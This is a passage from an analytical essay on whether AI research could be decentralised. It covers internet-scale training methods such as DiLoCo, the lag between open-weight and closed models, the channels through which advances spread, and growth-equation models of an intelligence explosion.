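where θ_old is the set of starting weights and θₘ is the set that site m has after its H steps. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ_old, which gives the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. The model then moves faster in directions on which successive rounds agree.

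A model with 150 million weights trained across eight sites reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is another measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30, while communicating 500 times as often. Combining the sites' work every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model in the study had only 400 million weights. *OpenDiLoCo*, an independent replication, soon showed that the method worked between real sites in four countries on two continents.

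Sites can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Covenant AI, a company that organises training over the internet, does this. Each site divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and uses 12 more bits to record its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The site keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so it eventually sends small changes that keep recurring.

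For example, suppose several sites are training a model with 70 billion weights, and each step takes ten seconds. At 2 bytes per weight, a full set of changes is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the sites sent it after every step, their chips would be working less than 1% of the time. Now suppose they use both savings, compressing the changes to 35 gigabytes and sending them once every 500 steps. Sending takes 280 seconds and the 500 steps take 5,000, so communication adds about 6% to the computing time. Downloading an equally large update would add another 6%. But a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, which can avoid most of the delay.

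Adding sites makes the result worse. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with ordinary training, using the same amount of data for both. These are the differences in loss:

| Weights in the model | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
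| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and DiLoCo did better than ordinary training in tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result. This extrapolates very far from eight sites, but it suggests that the method suits a few dozen well-equipped organisations better than thousands of hobbyists.

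### The largest runs over the internet

These are the main language models trained from scratch on scattered machines. The computation for each is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Organiser | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved only |
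| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research, on its Psyche network | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved only |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open |

Covenant-72B used the most computation of the four. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes to the model, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report that the finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 32.7 for INTELLECT-1. Llama 2 came out in 2023, almost three years before Covenant-72B.

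Anyone could join, but a DiLoCo site has to hold the entire model, so each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in a typical round, so roughly 135 chips were working at once, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses.

Covenant AI had to check participants' work because they were strangers who earned rewards for it. A validator applied a participant's changes to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on small samples of text. If the changes helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, the participant received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so no single participant could dominate an update.

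Pluralis-8B shows that people with much cheaper hardware can take part in training. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages, so each machine had to hold only one. They compressed the signals passing between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and training continued despite 607 departures. Training was 63% as efficient as in a data centre with H100s. However, the run used only about a twentieth of the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

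0G Labs, a blockchain company, disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest such run. 0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. It promised to retrain the model publicly and release the weights. The number of weights isn't enough to tell which run used more computation, since a bigger model trained on much less text can require less.

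In all these projects, one organiser chose the model's design and the training data, and ran the service that admitted participants. The participants owned the chips but made few of the research decisions. This kind of training could supply the hardware for a distributed takeoff, but the organisers would still need a way to choose among many people's discoveries.

### How far the method could grow

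In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

The growth rates since 2020 probably won't hold, because much of that growth came from a very small base and the recent pace looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than for frontier training runs. Two runs are not enough to establish a trend, but Pluralis's run in July was no larger.

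Epoch AI is optimistic about the technical side. INTELLECT-1 used fairly simple methods, and better compression alone might allow a model eight times as large, with 64 times as much computation. The harder problem is getting enough chips. For comparison, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak had enough computing power to do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same amount spent on AI chips would allow a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, which was still frontier scale at the end of 2025.

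From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. The upper figure depends on whether people can make money from the network. Bitcoin's machines can't train language models, so the comparison only shows how much people will invest in a network that pays them well. Bitcoin miners receive a currency they can sell immediately, while the owners of an openly released model have no obvious way to earn back what they spent on it.

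### One company with many sites

The same methods also help the leading companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train models over the internet from large cloud companies that spread a training run across their own data centres and keep full control of it.

Google has gone furthest in this direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training took less than a twentieth of the time conventional methods would have needed on those links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. Models trained with the two methods scored almost the same on standard tests, 64.1% and 64.4%.

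In this version, a central program combines changes from whichever sites are ready once a minimum number have reported, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. Because it doesn't wait for every site, a broken chip stops only its own site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. When the chips worked as one unit, they spent 40% of their time on useful training, even if the system could carry on without the broken parts. Dividing them into 16 groups raised this to 86%, though only a very large company could take advantage of that.

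Google can also combine older and newer chips in one run and use otherwise idle capacity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, too much power to find easily in one place. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Low-communication training may help outsiders, but it may also increase the leaders' advantage, because the company that invented it has far more chips to connect.

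### Starting from an open-weight model

Outsiders can avoid most of the cost by improving a model that someone else has already trained. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, six times as many as Covenant-72B, and anybody can download the model. Post-training a small model in the ByteDance experiment cost only about $12,000.

Part of this work is also easy to spread across locations. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Machines in different places can produce the attempts separately. They can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each update.

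Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 scattered machines generated the attempts used to train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. These machines did four times as much computation as the ones that updated the model's weights. For INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run, Prime Intellect returned to a single cluster. A company that can rent enough chips in one place may have little reason to use a scattered network, even if it knows how to run one.

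Building on open-weight models also leaves outsiders dependent on the companies that release them. If those companies stopped, outsiders could keep improving the last release, but it would fall further behind the frontier. Some discoveries, such as a better design or a more efficient way to pre-train, are of little use in a finished model. Getting their full benefit means training a new model from scratch, which requires a large cluster.

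## How fast models and methods spread from the leaders

Outsiders who build on other companies' work depend on how soon it reaches them. Gains spread through open-weight releases, papers and code, paid access to models, training on another model's outputs, staff who change jobs, and independent rediscovery. These channels transfer different things. A customer who pays to use a model gets its research ability on the day it goes on sale but learns almost nothing about how to build one. An engineer who joins a rival may know how to build the model but can't take it with them.

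### Open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its design as well as its abilities, because running the weights requires knowing how the layers fit together. For example, Moonshot changed how information travels through the network in Kimi K3. The company credits two such changes with about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Other developers can now try both changes in their own models.

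Developers who release a model's weights almost never release its training data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 Mozilla report that counted 16 notable open releases. None came with enough information about its data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Other developers can modify these models, but they couldn't recreate them from scratch.

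Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 chips for serving it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. People with a single consumer graphics card wait longer for frontier performance, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the wait at a year or less, based on a 2025 analysis.

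Many developers build on these releases. The newsletter Technically reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and that 70% of developers who made new models from existing ones since late 2023 had started from Qwen.

### Papers and code

A paper can spread a method to everyone at once, as happened with Muon, but each reader needs enough computing power to use it. The paper also has to include the important details, and the leading companies now leave many of them out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the training code, number of weights, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems.

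Anthropic has acknowledged withholding a method. Its Claude Mythos Preview model, announced in April 2026, improved on earlier models by more than the usual trend would suggest. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research but shared the details only with external reviewers because they were "research-sensitive", according to company documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*.

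It is harder to tell whether companies are publishing fewer papers, and what that would mean. A study described in an article quoted by Roughly Daily found that Chinese companies consistently publish more papers than American ones, but it didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their results. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, argues in the article that the format matters less than whether companies release enough code, data or weights for others to check and extend the work. By that standard, the leading American companies have become more secretive about their best models. We don't know how many useful methods they have kept secret.

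The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was encouraging academics to publish more open research because the leading AI companies were publishing less.

### Paid access

Paid access is the fastest channel. A start-up can use a new model for research as soon as it goes on sale, and keep the discoveries. Prime Intellect's best offline speedrun result came from Claude Fable 5, a model the company could not have built or downloaded.

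The seller decides who gets access and to what. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5, the public counterpart to Mythos Preview, passes some requests about sensitive subjects to an older model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

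Governments can also cut off access to a model. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, reports that US export controls made Fable 5 unavailable internationally three days after its launch on June 9, 2026, and that it returned on July 1. A foreign laboratory that relied on Fable 5 for its research would have lost access to it for almost three weeks.

Price is a smaller barrier because cheaper models are often nearly as good. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost an average of $13.04 per task on its main index, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored within four points of the leading model.

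### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This transfers skills and habits, at least for the kinds of questions the developer asked, and saves the developer from having to produce good training examples. It doesn't reveal the stronger model's design or how its owner trained it. Sellers can slow distillation by blocking suspicious customers or filtering requests. Fable 5's safeguards cover distillation.

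By July 22, 2026, the White House had accused a Chinese laboratory of covertly distilling Fable 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had gone on sale on July 16, 15 days after Fable 5 went back on sale, and Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute doubted that simple distillation could have produced such a strong model in that time. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot clearly used distillation, but that it explains only part of the result. Kimi K3 was also the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights, and its size alone could account for many of its gains. Dean Ball, quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, also thought distillation wasn't enough to explain the model's performance.

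If they are right, distillation helps followers keep up but doesn't free them from having to do their own research and train large models.

### Staff and rediscovery

Researchers who change employers take with them their judgement and their memory of which experiments failed. Papers rarely report failures, so this knowledge may save a new employer a lot of computing time. But the best-known researchers often move from one leading company to another. *Plotting AI model release cadence* gives two examples from one week in June 2026: Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, joined OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Such moves help the leading companies keep pace with one another but do little for universities. As agents take over more experiments, departing researchers may also remember a smaller share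 of what their company has learned.

Developers can rediscover a method knowing only that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have copied o1's reasoning from OpenAI's chatbot. DeepSeek still needed skilled researchers and many chips to build R1. After its release, other developers could start from R1's weights.

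### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one on December 3, 2026. He took each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, then found the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had matched 177 days earlier.

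These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure in October 2025 was three months. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 50% success.

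Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared models on an Epoch AI index of cyber tests. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.3's predecessor and a DeepSeek model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The predecessor did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the comparison doesn't show how soon open models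 would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

The most relevant gap for a distributed takeoff is in research ability, and it looks large. Artificial Analysis tested models on 70 scientific research tasks done on a computer. GPT-6 Astra completed 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best model whose weights were already public, completed 13%.

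### What the benchmark figures leave out

Open models trail closed ones by less on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and may do so unintentionally if the questions end up in the training data. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October 2026 so that 60% of it used private tests or hidden answers, the gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis also changed several of the tasks at the same time, so the private tests and hidden answers may explain only part of the increase.

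A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the leader is now. In a June 2026 example from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4 months measure how long ago a closed model had reached 51, not how long open models would take to reach 60.

Most importantly, these methods can only date a closed model from its release. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. He measured Ergo's lag from June 9, when Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April, Ergo was about eight months behind, not six. Even the eight-month figure excludes the time Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it.

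However, AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Open models are also much cheaper. On cyber tasks that both models could reliably solve, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the same money would buy about 45 times as many attempts. The extra attempts could help automated research if a computer can cheaply pick out the best one, but they won't help if the weaker model never has the right idea.

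### Why the same lag matters more when progress speeds up

Suppose software efficiency doubles every T months. If a follower's software is always L months behind the leader's, the leader gets more from the same hardware by a factor of

gap = 2^(L/T)

The exponent L/T is the number of doublings that take place during the lag.

| Software efficiency doubles every | Gap with a 3-month lag | Gap with a 6-month lag |
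|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 6 months | 1.4× | 2× |
| 3 months | 2× | 4× |
| 1 month | 8× | 64× |

Genewein and colleagues estimated that efficiency triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months. At that rate, a follower three months behind the leader could make up for the lag with about a third more chips. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lag would require eight times as many chips as the leader has.

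To keep the gap at 1.2 with monthly doublings, the lag would have to fall from three months to about a week. Ordinary release delays can be longer than that. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began selling access to the model, and with monthly doublings that delay alone would produce a gap of almost 1.3.

The formula assumes that the lag stays fixed as progress speeds up. It also applies to software, whereas benchmark scores depend partly on how much computing power a developer uses. If a company has far fewer chips and is three months behind on benchmarks, it may be less than three months behind in its methods. The eightfold figure therefore shows how quickly a lag can become serious, but it isn't a forecast for Moonshot.

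### Whether automated research would change the lag

The lag is the time the leader keeps an advance to itself plus the time others need to copy it once they can see it. Automated research could lengthen one and shorten the other.

Automated research would probably make copying faster. A follower's agents could read every new paper, try the methods and keep the useful ones. They might not need a paper, since nearly all the models in Prime Intellect's speedrun test arrived at the same ideas independently. In a related example from security, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 studied repairs to Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and worked out how to exploit the underlying flaws for roughly $1,000 per release attacked. Working out a training method from a hint would be harder, because testing each guess could require an expensive experiment.

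Mozilla's figures also suggest that open models are catching up. The length of task they can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about a year, but such extrapolations have a poor record. Dborin forecast a frontier open-source model for December 3, 2026 in the title of a blog post, *Prediction*, but Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind the frontier on that date.

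Some delays don't depend on how clever the agents are. If an improvement requires a new three-month pre-training run, a follower has to wait at least three months for the finished model. The leader faces the same delay but can start first.

Leaders might also keep their advances private for longer, as Toner and colleagues suggested. Selling access to a model gives rivals help with their research and outputs to train on. Suppose a company now keeps a model private for two months and rivals take three months after release to catch up, for a total lag of five months. If the company instead kept its models private for six months and rivals caught up one month after release, the total lag would rise to seven months. Public benchmarks would show the lag falling from three months to one, because they don't count the time before release.

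Competition limits how long a company can delay releasing a model. Stanford HAI describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable, so a company that delays risks losing customers to a rival, along with the revenue it needs to buy chips. This pressure would weaken if one company got well ahead. I therefore expect copying to get faster, but the leaders' release decisions could easily matter more.

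### Why companies release weights, and what could stop them

Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv, quoted by Big Technology, thinks large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft release open models mostly for publicity and to get people using their technology. He says a few researchers usually make the decision to release, and that it could change within a week. He doesn't know why Chinese companies release open models.

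Open releases attract users. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use many companies' models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Companies can also earn money from open models, because few customers have the hardware to run the largest ones themselves. Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

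Any cloud company can sell access to an open model, sometimes for less than its developer charges. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models while another provider charged $0.18. Closed models took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability. Moonshot has told investors that it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong, and shareholders may ask why it gives away its most expensive product. Alibaba kept its largest Qwen model closed in 2025 while releasing smaller ones.

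Safety concerns could also delay or end releases. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time, and that a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques still got past the released model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Some US officials want to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models, which would shrink the market for future releases.

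If Chinese releases ended, outsiders would have to wait for new models from other countries. By Raschka's figures, the best American release was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for the best Chinese release. If software efficiency doubled every month, relying on the American release would widen the efficiency gap from about eightfold to more than fiftyfold.

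## When the feedback loop would speed up or fade

Whether software efficiency could double every month depends on whether automated research grows faster than improvements become harder to find. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion use the same equation to compare these two rates.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the level of AI software, E for the amount of research under way, and g for the growth rate of A. Then

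g = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the software is twice as good.

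The economist Charles Jones introduced this kind of equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In Jones's setting, E grows because the population does. Once AI systems do all the research, E depends on how good the software is and how much compute, C, is available to run it. If doubling A means that the same chips can do twice as much research, then E is proportional to A × C, and the equation becomes

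g = k · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, only A changes. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. At exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same threshold and notes that it applies only when compute is constant.

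### One path that fades and one that accelerates

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while in the other it takes 1.5 times as many.

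| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (fading) | Months | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find on both paths. But the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress slows only if the work required more than doubles. The value of r is about 0.63 on the fading path and 1.7 on the accelerating one. Four doublings take more than 16 months on the first path and less than six on the second. If the second path continued, the doublings would get so short that an infinite number would fit into eight months. Something would intervene before then, such as a physical limit on what the chips can do.

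Progress can still be fast while the feedback loop fades. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in less than a year. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Progress also continues at a low r if compute keeps growing. The growth rate settles when the extra research effort just offsets the extra difficulty. At that point, software doubles r / (1 − r) times for each doubling of compute, or about 2.3 times if r is 0.7. Automation could also speed up the rest of the economy, including chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors, and growth in the simulation became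 infinite within six years.

### How researchers estimate r

It is possible to estimate r before AI systems do all the research. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. In that case,

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

For example, r is 1.5 if software doubles three times while research effort doubles twice.

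In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to three fields, using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges were wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

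Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate if these estimates were right. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, the growth rate would rise tenfold in about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

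This would happen only if AI systems did all the research, r stayed at the same level while software became about 370 times as efficient, and nothing else, such as a shortage of data, held up the research.

The 17-month figure also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. But if both exponents were half as large, r would be the same and the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. Software would also have to become roughly 130,000 times as efficient, so it would be more likely to reach a limit first. Knowing that r is above 1 is therefore of little help in estimating how soon an explosion would become dramatic.

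λ and β are also hard to separate in the wider economy, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Those figures give an r of only 0.31. Estimates of r for AI are higher because AI software has improved quickly relative to the growth in research effort. For other kinds of software, the estimates Eth and Davidson collected range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem.

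### Whose research counts

Spillover makes r harder to measure. Language models use shortcuts between layers inspired by work on computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the effort behind them. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, but this leaves out the academics whose ideas OpenAI used. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would make total effort grow more slowly and raise the estimate of r. But ideas from outside the leading companies may contribute little if they don't work in the largest models.

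The OpenAI figures give a lower estimate of r, just under 1. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while training became about three times as efficient each year.

All of these estimates come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute constant could cut r by a factor of three, which would put all their estimates below 1. That calculation assumes extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction, halving their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%, if people don't deliberately slow it down.

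I don't think the evidence supports a much narrower range. It also applies better to a field than to a single company, because the people in these historical datasets could read one another's papers. A company that stopped learning from outsiders would have less research to draw on than they did.

### How far and how fast an explosion would go

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates this from several other questions. These include how suddenly AI takes over the research, how much faster progress becomes at first, how fast it eventually gets, and where it levels off.

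The initial jump in the number of researchers could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research, agents used about 500,000 tokens on tasks with a time limit of up to eight hours. If that many tokens equals a day's work by an expert, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, though they say the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

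Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined the initial jump with estimates of r and of how much software can still improve. They assumed that full automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times as efficient before reaching its limit, and that r would fall steadily as software approached that limit. They held the amount of compute constant.

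| Amount of progress, at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that extra compute accounts for half of all recent progress, so three years of progress at the recent pace is equivalent to six years of software progress. Much of the 60% comes from the initial jump. Even if r were exactly 1, the median speed-up of 8 would produce eight years of software progress in the first year, equivalent to four years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, but it suggests that progress could still be very fast for a year if r were slightly below 1.

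These models also treat progress as continuous, with each small improvement immediately helping the next. In practice, developers have to finish an improvement and put it to use before the next round can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that infinite growth in a finite time is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, such as the time needed to train a model, growth may accelerate for a while and then settle at a fast but steady rate. Progress would eventually level off as software approached its limit.

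Training could become quicker as software improves. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. Ord doubts that rounds can keep getting shorter forever. In a distributed takeoff, some rounds would also include the time it takes for one owner's discovery to reach another, so rounds might stop getting shorter sooner.

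### When extra researchers stop helping

Another weakness of the standard equation is that it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. The equation therefore implies that enough researchers could always double the quality of the software in ten minutes.

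Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), he gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers there are, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools might shorten this process. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let the engineers test many changes at once.

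He therefore adds another quantity, P, for the technology that lets researchers divide up their work and recombine the results. Whichever is scarcer, research effort or this technology, limits how much research is useful:

useful effort = the smaller of E and P

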